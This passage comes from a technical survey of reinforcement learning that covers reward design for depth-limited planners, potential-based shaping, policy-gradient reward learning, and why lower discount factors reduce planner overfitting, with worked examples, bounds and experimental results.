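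Two further worlds each contained an area that the agent's model could not represent correctly, a dark room in one and a strong fan in the other. A penalty for entering places where the model's predictions had been wrong, combined with a small bonus for untried actions, raised the average from 0.014 to 0.090 in the dark-room world and from 0.034 to 0.081 in the fan world. A single set of rounded weights worked almost as well in both. In each case the helpful reward addressed a specific limitation of the agent, which suggests that designers should start from the agent's limits when looking for candidate rewards.

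### Why shaping changes what a shallow planner does

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding toward its goal, and found that without a matching penalty for riding away, it went in circles to collect the bonus repeatedly. A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed which additions to a reward leave the optimal policies unchanged. For each step from s to s′, they add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ, called the potential, is any function of the state. An unbounded planner therefore gains nothing from this method, which is known as potential-based shaping.

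For a planner that looks d steps ahead, the total contribution of the shaping terms along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_d is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(d−1)[γΦ(s_d) − Φ(s_{d−1})]

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state except the last. What remains is

γ^d Φ(s_d) − Φ(s₀)

The second part depends only on the current state, so it is the same for every action and cannot affect the choice. The first part is exactly a leaf evaluation. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, this part vanishes as d grows, so shaping has no effect on a planner with unlimited depth. It still affects a shallow planner, because the potential at the leaf is discounted less. With γ = 0.99, the potential keeps 90% of its weight at depth 10 and 37% at depth 100.

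If Φ is the true optimal value V_opt, one step of search is enough. A planner of depth 1 then scores each action as

R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) V_opt(s′) − V_opt(s)

Apart from the last term, this is the expression that the Bellman equation maximizes, so the planner chooses an optimal action. In the left-or-right task of the first section (0.5 and then 0.5 on the left, 0 and then 2 on the right), a planner of depth 1 goes left. The optimal values are 2 at the start, 0.5 after going left and 2 after going right. With these values as potentials and no discounting, the shaped reward for the first step is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1 on the left and 0 + 2 − 2 = 0 on the right, so the same planner now goes right.

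A bad potential does harm in the same way. If the state after going left has a potential of 3 and all others have 0, a planner of depth 1 would go left even if the right branch gave 100 on its second step. A planner of depth 2 would also count the −3 for leaving that state and would choose correctly.

### What a reward can do that a leaf evaluation cannot

Chess programs have used leaf evaluations since Claude Shannon described the method in 1950. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) compare them with designed rewards in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*. They use the cancellation above to show that every leaf evaluation has an equivalent shaping reward, and vice versa, then prove that rewards in general can do more. For example, a reward can favor one of two paths that start and end in the same states, have the same length and earn the same objective reward,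 but pass through different states in between. A leaf evaluation must score these paths equally because it depends only on the final state.

This extra freedom doesn't help if depth is the planner's only limit. A planner that considers every possible outcome for d steps and has the true optimal values at the leaves already acts optimally. In the foraging world, those values would therefore have worked at least as well as the recency bonus if the designer had known them. The bonus is more practical because a designer can write it down without first solving the task.

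Most planners cannot consider every outcome, and their errors arise throughout the search. Sparse Sampling, a method that tries a fixed number of randomly drawn next states for each action, has noisy estimates at every level. It tends to overrate its options because it always passes the highest estimate up the tree. For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher of the two is 0.5 on average. UCT estimates an action's value by averaging over everything it tried afterward, including poor moves. If the best reply is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and the search has tried each once, it rates the position at 0.5 instead of 1. Even perfect leaf values do not correct such errors. Rewards given along the way can at least partly offset them, for instance by penalizing steps next to a danger that a small sample often misses.

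Sorg and colleagues tested this in small random mazes with a start, a goal and eight pits that send the agent back to the start. They compared leaf evaluations with general rewards, which had a separate entry for each combination of state, action and next state, and tuned both by the same method. With Sparse Sampling and two sampled outcomes per action, the general rewards outperformed leaf evaluations at every depth from 1 to 4, over 100 trials. With UCT in mazes without random movement, the general rewards came close to optimal behavior at all tested depths up to 15, while leaf evaluations helped less as the search got deeper.

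Sparse Sampling with the exact optimal values at its leaves did better at depth 1 than at depth 3. When the leaf values are perfect, a deeper search can only add errors, so the shorter horizon was better here even apart from requiring less computation. For UCT at depth 5, leaf values tuned for performance beat the true optimal values, so the best leaf values depend on how the search uses them.

Sorg's thesis repeats the comparison in the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions. Each planner used UCT with 100 simulated games per move and played against an opponent that planned to the same depth with the plain objective reward. The adjustable reward and the leaf evaluation used the same 64 features, one for each square of the board. At depth 2 the adjustable reward had no advantage. At depth 16 it beat every leaf evaluation, and its player scored about 0.94 points per game against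 the depth-2 opponent, while the best depth-2 player scored 0.88. At depth 32 the best reward and the best leaf evaluation were statistically indistinguishable. Sorg suspects that 100 simulated games were too few for such long lines of play and gave estimates too poor for either method to repair.

### Learning the reward while acting

Brute-force search works for two or three weights but not for hundreds. In 2010 Sorg, Singh and Lewis published policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), a method that adjusts the internal reward while the agent is acting. Because a planner converts rewards into actions by a fixed procedure, the weights θ in the internal reward determine the policy. The agent can therefore improve these weights with the policy gradient method that Baxter and Bartlett had analyzed.

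For this to work, a small change in the weights must produce a small change in behavior. The agent therefore chooses actions at random, with a strong preference for those that the planner scores highly:

μ(a|s) = exp(τQ_d(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(τQ_d(s, b))

A large τ makes the agent choose the top-scoring action almost every time. The next step is to find out how each score depends on the weights, which Sorg computes with a recursion like the one used in planning:

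∇Q_d(s, a) = ∇R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(s′, b*)

Here b* is the best action in s′, and ∇ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to the weights. Both recursions visit the same states, so the agent can compute them together. After it has taken action a and received the objective reward r, it updates a running record z and then the weights:

z ← ξz + τ[∇Q_d(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) ∇Q_d(s, b)]

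θ ← θ + α(rz − λθ)

The record z shows which weights favored the agent's recent actions. If a reward follows, those weights move to make the actions more likely. The number α sets the step size, and λ keeps the weights from growing without limit. The factor ξ trades bias against noise, as the discount does in Baxter and Bartlett's method, and is separate from the discount γ used for planning. The planner uses only the internal reward, while the updates use only the objective reward.

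The left-or-right task again gives a small example. Suppose that a planner of depth 1 receives an adjustable bonus θ for going right, that θ starts at 0, and that τ is 1. The planner scores left at 0.5 and right at 0, so it goes right with probability 0.38. When it does, it collects 2 in total, and θ rises by 2 × 0.62 = 1.24 times α. When it goes left, it collects 1, and θ falls by 0.38 times α. On average θ rises by 0.24 times α per attempt, and it continues to rise until the planner nearly always goes right. (This assumes that the agent credits the whole total to its one choice and that λ is 0.)

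Sorg proves that under fairly standard conditions the weights converge, typically to a local optimum. At depth 1 the planner's score is the internal reward, and PGRD becomes the older policy-gradient method. In a foraging world with slightly unreliable movement, where seven steps of search were enough, PGRD adjusted a table of 324 rewards. Every planner with a depth below 7 improved, while the depth-7 planner had no room to improve. Deeper planners did better with the same amount of experience. With a compact reward based on recency, PGRD learned faster at depths 4 to 6 but never reached the optimum at lower depths.

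A flexible reward can even make up for a wrong model. For any desired scores S(s, a), the designer can set

R(s, a) = S(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) max_b S(s′, b)

With this reward, a planner of unlimited depth computes the scores S no matter how wrong its model T is. But the reward then has to encode the whole policy, and the planning contributes nothing. Sorg tested this by giving agents a model of the foraging world without its inner walls. The agents still learned to behave optimally but needed more than ten times as long. The planner of depth 1, which does not use the model, learned fastest.

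### Atari games

These experiments, including the one in Othello, used features chosen by hand. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) replaced them with a neural network that takes the last four screen images of an Atari game as input and outputs a bonus for each possible action. The internal reward is the change in the game's score plus this bonus. UCT plans with this reward, using the game emulator as an exact model, so errors come from the limits of the search.

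The planner simulated 100 futures of 100 frames each and chose an action on every fourth frame, so it looked about 25 decisions ahead. A bonus h steps into a simulated future affects the score of the first action with weight γ^h/n, where n is the number of futures that began with that action. The program uses these weights to calculate how to adjust the network. The original PGRD was too noisy for a network of this size and sometimes made its parameters diverge. Guo and colleagues therefore subtracted the running average reward from each reward used in the update, a standard way to reduce noise.

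They trained one network for each of 25 games, for up to 5,000 games or a million steps, and measured the average score over 20 games. The bonus significantly improved the score in 18 of the 25. Computing the bonus raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds, so for a fair comparison they also ran two variants of the planner without it, one with twice the depth and one with twice as many simulated futures. Both variants took slightly longer per decision than the planner with the bonus.

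| Game | No bonus | No bonus, twice the depth | No bonus, twice the futures | Learned bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star Gunner | 21,050 | 33,000 | 22,755 | 826,785 |
| Q*bert | 2,706 | 6,444 | 4,456 | 47,599 |
| Demon Attack | 5,696 | 72,968 | 67,166 | 121,472 |
| Breakout | 48 | 516 | 79 | 746 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,928 | 6,259 | 4,967 | 10,312 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 2,154 | 1,516 | 1,824 |
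| Asterix | 11,700 | 99,728 | 77,211 | 60,353 |
| Up'n Down | 127,515 | 109,083 | 144,410 | 103,351 |

The bonus beat both variants in 15 of the 25 games, and across all 25 the median score with the bonus was 1.26 times that of the better variant. Some of the largest gains look smaller in this comparison. In Demon Attack, the bonus multiplied the score by 21, but doubling the depth alone multiplied it by 13. The bonus was most valuable in games like Star Gunner and Q*bert, where doubling the search achieved little.

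In Q*bert, a player who jumps off the edge of the pyramid loses a life only after a long fall, during which the score doesn't change. The trained network gave jumps off the edge a negative bonus and the alternatives positive ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, it penalized continuing toward an enemy. The planner could then avoid these dangers without simulating the game up to the loss of a life. A good leaf evaluation could also have helped the planner avoid some of them, but the study did not include one, so its results do not show whether reward bonuses or leaf evaluations are better for Atari.

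### When the search for a reward has to pay for itself

The 300-millisecond figure includes the time to use the bonus but not the training time. If each of the million training steps is one decision, training for a single game takes up to three and a half days. The designer could have used that computation for planning. The same objection applies to the foraging experiment, because its search over weights ran the agent for 10,000 steps per candidate.

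Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) had already addressed this problem in *Strong Mitigation*. They call mitigation weak if a better internal reward exists, however much computation it takes to find. Mitigation is strong if an agent that uses some of its own computation to search for the reward still does better than one that uses all of it for planning. Weak mitigation may be enough for a designer who will use the same agent for a long time, because the computation used in the search is then spread over many decisions. An agent with a fixed time per decision needs strong mitigation.

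Their design nests one search inside another. An inner agent, the actor, plans with whatever internal reward it currently has. An outer agent, the critic, observes the objective reward and decides which internal reward the actor should use next. Let τ now stand for the computing time available per decision. The nested agent's result is the best average objective reward over all settings θ, such as planning depths, whose total cost fits within the limit:

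max_θ E[U(h)], subject to cost(critic + actor with settings θ) ≤ τ

The conventional agent has the same time limit but doesn't run a critic, so it can plan further ahead. If the time allows either six steps of ordinary planning or four steps plus a critic, the critic helps only if the nested agent does better at depth 4 than the conventional agent does at depth 6.

PGRD can serve as the critic. If there are only a few candidate rewards, the critic can instead treat them like slot machines with unknown payouts and try them in turn. But one step with a new reward reveals little about it, because the actor may still be in a bad position from the previous reward, or the new one may take many steps to improve performance. The critic therefore keeps each reward for a while and gradually learns how long it needs to do so. For a critic of this type, Bratman and colleagues give a theorem that the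 nested agent will, with high probability, come close to the performance of an actor that had the best candidate reward from the start. The number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the time that reward needs to take effect.

The theorem does not establish strong mitigation, because it compares agents with the same planning depth and leaves out the extra depth that the conventional agent could reach with the computation the nested agent spends searching for rewards. Bratman and colleagues therefore tested strong mitigation in experiments with a fixed limit on processor time per decision. The nested agents did better than the conventional ones in several small worlds and in Othello, and with several planning methods, including UCT. The small worlds had been built to match particular limits with suitable rewards, so Othello is stronger evidence that the search can improve performance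 enough to justify its computation in a task not designed for the purpose.

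## Shorter horizons for models estimated from data, 2015 to 2025

A planner that has estimated its model from too few observations may choose badly, even if it can represent values exactly and search as far as it needs to. In 2015 Jiang and colleagues showed that such a planner often does better with a shorter horizon than the designer's, and explained this as a form of overfitting.

### Planning as curve fitting

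A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through any ten data points, including their measurement errors, and will often predict an eleventh point badly. A straight line fits the ten points less closely but may well predict better. With thousands of points, the risk of fitting the errors is smaller, and the curve can predict better than the line.

In planning, the observed transitions correspond to the data points, and the policies the planner might return correspond to the candidate curves. Certainty-equivalence planning picks the policy with the highest value in the estimated model, just as curve fitting picks the curve closest to the data. Jiang and colleagues propose that the guidance discount γ controls how many policies the planner can choose from.

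They checked for the usual signs of overfitting in 1,000 random tasks with γ_eval = 0.99. They observed each action in each state 2, 5, 10 or 20 times, planned with various discounts, and scored each policy under γ_eval in both the estimated model and the true task. The score in the estimated model kept improving as γ rose toward 0.99, but the score in the true task peaked at an intermediate γ and then fell. With more observations, the peak moved to higher discounts.

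### How the discount limits the candidates

Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that one action's immediate reward is 0.2 higher than another's. Later rewards can offset a difference of at most γ/(1−γ), the discounted value of receiving 1 instead of 0 at every later step. With γ = 0.1 this limit is 0.11, so the planner chooses the action with the higher immediate reward whatever the transition data. With γ = 0.5 the limit is 1, so misleading transition data can lead the planner to choose the other action.

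Jiang and colleagues make this idea exact. For fixed states, actions and rewards, let Π_γ be the set of policies that are optimal at discount γ under at least one transition function. At γ = 0 the transitions don't matter, so the set contains a single policy, unless two actions tie for the highest immediate reward in some state. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set. For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. (This last claim requires that the best available reward differ between at least two states.)

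To prove that the set never shrinks, they slow the task down. Take a policy that is optimal at discount γ under the transitions T, and let γ′ be a higher discount. Change the transitions so that at every step the agent stays where it is with probability α and otherwise moves as before:

T′(s′|s, a) = (1−α) T(s′|s, a) + α · (1 if s′ = s, otherwise 0), with α = (1 − γ/γ′)/(1−γ)

Under the new transitions and the discount γ′, the value of a state under any policy π satisfies

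V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ′ [ αV(s) + (1−α) Σ_s′ T(s′|s, π(s)) V(s′) ]

Moving the αV(s) term to the left and dividing by 1 − γ′α gives the Bellman equation for the original task at discount γ, with every reward multiplied by (1−γ)/(1−γ′). Every policy's values therefore grow by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A policy that is optimal at γ for the original transitions is also optimal at γ′ for the slower ones. With γ = 0.5 and γ′ = 0.9, for example, α is 8/9, so the agent moves on once in nine steps on average, and every value is five times as large.

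To show how large the set becomes, they choose the state with the highest available reward and another state whose best reward is lower. The policy must take the best immediate action in these two states but may do anything elsewhere. They then define transitions so that an agent can never leave the worse state. From any other state, the policy's action leads to the better state and all other actions lead to the worse one. If γ is high enough, following the policy is worth any loss of immediate reward.

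Jiang and colleagues describe this number as "almost all" of the policies. For 10 states and 2 actions, their formula guarantees only 256 of the 1,024 policies. But the construction works for any two states with different best rewards. If every state has a different best reward, it covers every policy that takes the best immediate action in at least two states, which is 1,013 of the 1,024.

In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) estimated how fast the set grows between the two extremes, which the theorem does not specify. For tasks of the same size, they drew random transition functions until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. The number of policies rose gradually with γ, so the discount can be used to control the size of the set. Their fitted curve reaches only about 20 policies at γ = 0.99. Most of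 the 1,013 are optimal only under unusual transitions that random draws rarely produce.

### The bound on the planning loss

Petrik and Scherrer had split the planning loss into a discount error and an approximation error. Jiang and colleagues keep the discount error and replace the other part with an estimation error that depends on the number of observations. They assume that the agent knows the rewards, that none are negative, and that it has observed every action in every state n times. With probability at least 1 − δ,

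planning loss ≤ R_max (γ_eval − γ) / [(1−γ_eval)(1−γ)] + [2R_max / (1−γ)²] · √[ ln(2|S||A||Π_γ|/δ) / (2n) ]

The derivation of the estimation error starts with one state, one action and one candidate policy. The action's estimated value is an average over n observed outcomes, each worth between 0 and R_max/(1−γ). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, implies that this average is unlikely to miss the true mean by much more than the range divided by √n. This margin must hold for all states, actions and candidate policies at once, so their numbers appear inside the logarithm. One-step errors accumulate over the horizon, which contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ). The 2 in front is needed because the planner may both overestimate the policy it picks and underestimate the one it should have picked.

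For 10 states, 2 actions, γ_eval = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and 95% confidence, the bound is easy to minimize by hand. Counting all 1,024 policies at every discount and writing h for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), it becomes

100 − h + ch², with c = 2√[ln(819,200)/(2n)]

With 1,000 observations per state-action pair, c is 0.165. The bound is smallest at h = 1/(2c), or about 3 steps (γ = 0.67), where it equals 98.5. Every policy in this task is worth between 0 and 100, so the loss cannot exceed 100 even without the bound.

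| Observations per state-action pair | γ with the lowest bound | Lowest bound | Bound at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 98.5 | 1,650 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 95.2 | 522 |
| 100,000 | 0.967 | 84.9 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9896 | 52.1 | 52.2 |

In experiments on random tasks of this size, Jiang and colleagues measured average losses below 5 with only a few observations per pair. The bound correctly implies that the best horizon lengthens with more data, but it cannot be used to estimate the loss or choose γ. Like Petrik and Scherrer's bounds, it grows faster with the horizon than losses in a fixed task can.

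The number of policies also contributes less to the bound than the overfitting explanation suggests, because it appears only inside a logarithm and a square root. Going from 1,024 policies to one would reduce the estimation error by about 30%, whereas lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.67 reduces the factor 1/(1−γ)² more than a thousandfold. In a task this small, the bound favors short horizons mostly because errors accumulate and values grow with the horizon. The number of policies matters more in larger tasks. With 1,000 states and 2 actions, going from all policies to one would shrink the estimation error about eightfold.

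Counting policies also works only if the agent knows the rewards. If the rewards could vary along with the transitions, any policy could be optimal at any discount. Jiang and colleagues therefore proved a similar bound using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit noise. They labeled each observed outcome +1 or −1 at random and measured how closely the values under some policy could match the labels. Averaged over 10,000 random tasks, this measure rose steadily with γ, though they did not prove that it always does.

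### Experiments with random tasks

The main experiment used 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to 5 of the 10 states, with random probabilities, and had a random average reward between 0 and 1. The agent received 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories, each with 10 random actions from a random starting state. This gave 2.5 to 25 observations per state-action pair on average. For pairs that never occurred in the data, the model used a reward of 0.5 and equal probabilities for all next states.

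Jiang and colleagues drew 1,000 datasets of each size for each task and planned with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, plus 0.99. The loss followed a U-shaped curve as γ increased. More data lowered the loss and moved its minimum to a higher γ. In almost all of the 1,000 tasks, the best γ rose with the amount of data. The average best γ stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 trajectories.

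That average understates how high a safe discount could be. Neighboring discounts often produce the same policy, and Jiang and colleagues broke ties at random. Even with a perfect model, all discounts above the Blackwell threshold would tie, so the average choice would fall well below 0.99. The increase in loss at high discounts is better evidence that the full horizon does harm.

Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the U-shape, then found a curve that was nearly its mirror image when they instead planned for an agent that takes a random action with probability ε. A policy that must perform well despite random actions cannot rely on a long, precise sequence of moves that works only in the estimated model. Intermediate values of ε worked best, and the best ε fell as the data grew. Arumugam and colleagues also proved a general version of the trade-off. For any restricted set of policies, the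 loss is at most the loss from the restriction plus twice the largest error in the estimated value of any policy in the set. Lowering the discount factor is therefore one of several ways to keep a planner from exploiting errors in its model.

The best horizon depends on how accurate the model is, and more data from the same task is not the only way to improve accuracy. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, considered an agent that faces a series of similar tasks and blends the transition frequencies observed in the current task with the average from earlier ones. The weight on the earlier tasks is

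1 / [σ²(1 + 1/t)m + 1]

where m is the number of observations per state-action pair in the current task, t is the number of tasks so far, and σ limits how far the probabilities in any task differ from the overall average. With σ = 0.1 and many earlier tasks, this weight is 95% for m = 5 but only 9% for m = 1,000. In a random task with 10 states, giving more weight to the true average both lowered the planning loss and raised the best γ. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the discount slowly as the agent gains experience across tasks.

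*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the policy-counting argument to agents that infer a reward from an expert's behavior. When there are only a few demonstrations, a lower discount factor reduces overfitting by limiting the number of policies the inferred reward can produce.

### Search depth in RockSample

Jiang and colleagues also tested planning depth when the planner had an exact model. They used RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot with an unreliable sensor must decide which rocks to collect. The robot can hold infinitely many beliefs about the rocks, so exact planning is impossible. For planning, Jiang and colleagues used UCT, whose search tree serves as a rough local model that becomes more accurate with more simulated trajectories.

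They ran UCT with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 trajectories per decision and with depths of up to about 20 steps, although an episode usually lasts hundreds of steps. They retuned UCT's exploration parameter for each combination. Reward peaked at an intermediate depth for all three trajectory counts, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories. They fixed the number of trajectories, not the total number of simulated steps, so searches beyond the best depth did worse despite using more computation. The theorems do not cover search trees, so this result supports the analogy with overfitting but is not an application of the bound.

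### Choosing the discount from the data

A lower discount factor can help, but the designer still has to choose its value. Testing several values in the real task may be slow or dangerous. Jiang and colleagues propose cross-validation, a standard statistical method for choosing settings that uses only the data already collected.

The designer divides the recorded transitions at random into k equal parts and sets one part aside. The planner estimates a model from the remaining parts and computes a policy for each candidate γ. The designer then estimates a second model from the part set aside and uses it to score the policies under γ_eval, the designer's own discount. After repeating this with each part set aside in turn, the designer picks the γ with the highest average score.

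In planning, unlike in most statistical problems, such a score can be wrong on average, because a state's value is not a linear function of the transition probabilities. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent leaves it with probability 1/2 at each step and earns nothing afterward. With γ_eval = 0.99, the state is worth 1/(1 − 0.495), or about 2. In a validation model built from a single observation, the agent either stays forever, which gives a value of 100, or leaves after one step, which gives a value of 1. The estimated value therefore averages 50.5, even though the estimated probability of leaving is right on average.

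Jiang and colleagues warn that small validation sets make the task look less random than it is, so a shortsighted policy may score too well. As the validation sets grow, this bias shrinks much faster than the random variation in the scores.

They tested three-fold cross-validation on 10,000 random tasks. Fixed discounts of 0.3 and 0.6 performed poorly when data was plentiful, as did 0.99 when data was scarce. Cross-validation came close to the best fixed discount at every sample size. The tasks were small, and the random actions in the data visited most state-action pairs. In a large task with sparse data, the validation model could lack important transitions, and the experiment does not show how well the method would work in that case.

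### Task properties that make a short horizon cheap

With an exact model, only the discount error remains. The general bound on this error is set by the worst possible task, but in many tasks a shortsighted agent does almost as well as a farsighted one. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) looked for measurable properties of tasks that explain why the loss is often smaller than the bound. Some concern only the rewards, some only the transitions, and others how the two interact.

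Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, build on two of them. The value-function variation κ is the largest difference between the values of any two states under the best policy for discount γ. It is small if the agent's position hardly matters for its future. The action variation δ measures how much the choice of action can change where the agent goes next:

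δ = max over s, a, b of Σ_s′ |T(s′|s, a) − T(s′|s, b)|

It is 0 if actions have no influence on the next state, and 2 if two actions in some state can never lead to the same place. With these definitions, the bound that Jiang, Singh and Tewari proved is

discount error ≤ κ · (γ_eval − γ)/(1−γ_eval) · (δ/2) / [1 − γ_eval(1 − δ/2)]

The proof rewrites the long-horizon value of a policy as a series of short-horizon values:

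V_γ_eval(s) = V_γ(s) + (γ_eval − γ) Σ_k γ_eval^(k−1) E[V_γ(s_k)], for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here s_k is the state after k steps. The policy that is best under γ has the highest V_γ in every state, so it can do worse than another policy only by leading to worse states later. If two policies start in the same state, their state probabilities diverge only gradually, with a summed difference of at most 2 − 2(1 − δ/2)^k after k steps. Multiplying by κ/2 converts this to a difference in value, and summing the series gives the bound.

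With γ_eval = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the general bound on the discount error is 90. If κ is 1, the new bound is at most 9, even with the maximum δ of 2. Lowering δ to 0.2 only reduces the bound to 8.3, and lowering it to 0.02 reduces it to 4.5. Even slight control over the next state adds up over a hundred steps, so the action variation lowers the bound substantially only when δ/2 is about as small as 1 − γ_eval. In most tasks with a long horizon, κ therefore matters more than δ.

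If δ is 0, the bound is 0 for every γ, and an agent that considers only the immediate reward is optimal. Researchers call such a task a contextual bandit. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose current suggestion does not affect the outcome of later ones.

### Combining structure with estimation error

Jiang, Singh and Tewari assume an exact model, and the 2015 bound does not account for the structure of the task. Lefebvre and Durand combine the two lines of work. They use the Blackwell discount factor, γ_B, as the evaluation discount and divide the loss into bias and variance. The bias is the loss from planning with a lower γ in the exact model. The variance is the further difference in value when the agent plans with the same γ in an estimated model.

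For the bias, they tighten the earlier bound by looking only at states where the policies for γ and γ_B choose different actions. The action variation over these states, δ₁, is 0 once γ reaches γ_B. Similarly, δ₂ covers only states where planning in the estimated model leads to a different action than planning in the exact one, so it falls to 0 as the model becomes accurate. With f(δ) = (δ/2)/[1 − γ_B(1 − δ/2)], their result is

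planning loss ≤ κ · (γ_B − γ)/(1−γ_B) · [f(δ₁) + f(δ₂)] + ε̂ · (1−γ)/(1−γ_B)

Here ε̂ is the loss that the estimated model causes when γ itself is the measure of success. A policy's loss can be larger when measured over the longer horizon, which explains the factor after ε̂. This factor is a disadvantage compared with the 2015 bound, in which ε̂ appears without it. The new bound is tighter exactly when

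ε̂ ≤ R_max/(1−γ) − κ[f(δ₁) + f(δ₂)]

Suppose γ is 0.9, γ_B is 0.99, κ and R_max are 1, and both values of f are at their maximum of 1. The structural bound is then 18 + 10ε̂, and the older bound is 90 + ε̂. At ε̂ = 1 they are 28 and 91, and the structural bound remains lower until ε̂ reaches 8. It is thus most useful when the model is fairly accurate and the values of different states are similar. Lefebvre and Durand tested the condition in random tasks with 1, 5, 25 and 50 observations per pair, and it held in roughly 80% or more of the tasks at every discount.

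A designer cannot calculate this bound in practice, because κ, both action variations and ε̂ depend on the true model. Lefebvre and Durand acknowledge this and offer the result as a guide to choosing a discount. A designer can use a short horizon if actions have little lasting effect, or if the states the agent ends up in tend to be equally good. They point out that a few states can give a task a very high Blackwell discount factor, and suggest discounts that vary from state to state as a possible remedy.

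### Partial observability

So far the agent has always known its current state. Many real agents have only incomplete or noisy observations, and Lefebvre and Durand argue that this makes short horizons more attractive. When several states look the same to the agent, the value of an observation is an average over those states, and these averages vary less than the state values themselves. Suppose one state is worth 10 and another 0. If one observation means a 75% chance of being in the better state and another means a 25% chance, the observations are worth 7.5 and 2.5. The two observations differ in value by 5, while the two states differ by 10.

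In their theorem, the action variation between observations is never larger than the action variation between the underlying states. For the value-function variation they prove

κ_obs ≤ ½ max over o, o′ of Σ_s |b(s|o) − b(s|o′)| · (κ_state + Δ)

where b(s|o) is the probability of being in state s given the observation o, or more generally given the agent's summary of its past. Δ is the most value that the agent loses in any state by acting on this summary instead of the state itself. In the example, the half-sum is 0.5. If two observations never share an underlying state, it is 1 and the guaranteed reduction disappears, which Lefebvre and Durand say is often the case. A large Δ can even allow more variation than in the fully observed task.

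They tested the idea on 10,000 random tasks with 10 states and 2 actions, merging the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of observations fell, and with a single observation, an agent with γ = 0 was optimal. A short horizon also reduced value less when the agent could distinguish fewer states. Even with full observation and γ = 0, the average loss in the worst state was at most about 4% of the best possible value. In random tasks of this kind, rewards are everywhere and actions have few lasting consequences, so shortsighted agents do well. Jiang and colleagues used very similar tasks in 2015, and the low discount factors that worked best there may not suit tasks with distant goals.

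The merged tasks also simplify partial observability in a way that favors short horizons. The calculation treats all states that share an observation as equally likely, even though the agent's earlier actions change these odds. For example, a runner may not be able to tell whether they are fresh or tired. Sprinting earns 3 when fresh and 0 when tired, and leaves the runner tired. Jogging always earns 1 and leaves the runner fresh. If both conditions are equally likely, sprinting earns 1.5 on average, so the merged model recommends it at every discount. But a runner who always sprints earns nothing after the first step, one who always jogs earns 1 per step, and one who remembers the last action and alternates averages 2. γ = 0 is optimal in the merged model only because the model averages away the effect of sprinting on the next step.

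Lefebvre and Durand also experimented with neural networks in Cartpole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and receives a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls, up to a total of 500. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning method, at discounts of 0, 0.24, 0.49, 0.73 and 0.98, and added random noise to the agent's readings of position, speed and angle. They trained 10 agents for each combination of discount and noise level and tested each agent in 100 episodes. Without noise, the longest horizon (γ = 0.98) did best. With a noise level of 0.1, a shorter horizon could do better, and with a level of 1 no agent learned the task.

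They attribute the result at moderate noise to a lower bias. But the bias is already zero for any discount above the Blackwell threshold, so a lower bias can at most make a short horizon match a long one. To do better, the short horizon must also reduce the errors that arise in training, which the experiment did not measure separately. They also kept PPO's other settings at the values recommended for γ = 0.98 without noise, and did not test agents with memory, which could have averaged out much of the noise over several readings.

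## Lower discounts in value learning and deep networks, 2015 to 2026

Like most deep reinforcement learning agents, Lefebvre and Durand's Cartpole agents learned values directly from experience, without estimating a model of their task, and used a neural network instead of a table. For such agents, the discount sets how far ahead the agent looks and also how strongly each value estimate depends on other estimates, which may be wrong.

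### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning changes a value estimate after every step. Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r. Its old estimate for s was V(s). It can now form a better-informed estimate, r + γV(s′), which contains one real reward. The agent moves the old estimate toward this target by a fraction α, the step size:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

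The target still contains an estimate, V(s′). If V(s′) is too high by 10, the target for s is too high by 10γ, and the error spreads to the states before s. Ten steps before s′, 35% of the original error remains at γ = 0.9 and 90% at γ = 0.99.

In a table, each state has its own entry, and real rewards eventually correct the errors. In a network, the states share parameters, so a change to V(s) also changes V(s′). A standard example has a single parameter w, with an estimate of w for one state and 2w for the next. All rewards are 0, so the correct w is 0. Updating the first state gives

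w ← w + α(γ · 2w − w) = w[1 + α(2γ − 1)]

If γ is below 1/2, w shrinks toward 0. If γ is above 1/2 and the agent keeps repeating this update, w grows without limit, because every increase in the estimate raises its own target even more. (Updating the second state often enough as well would prevent this.)

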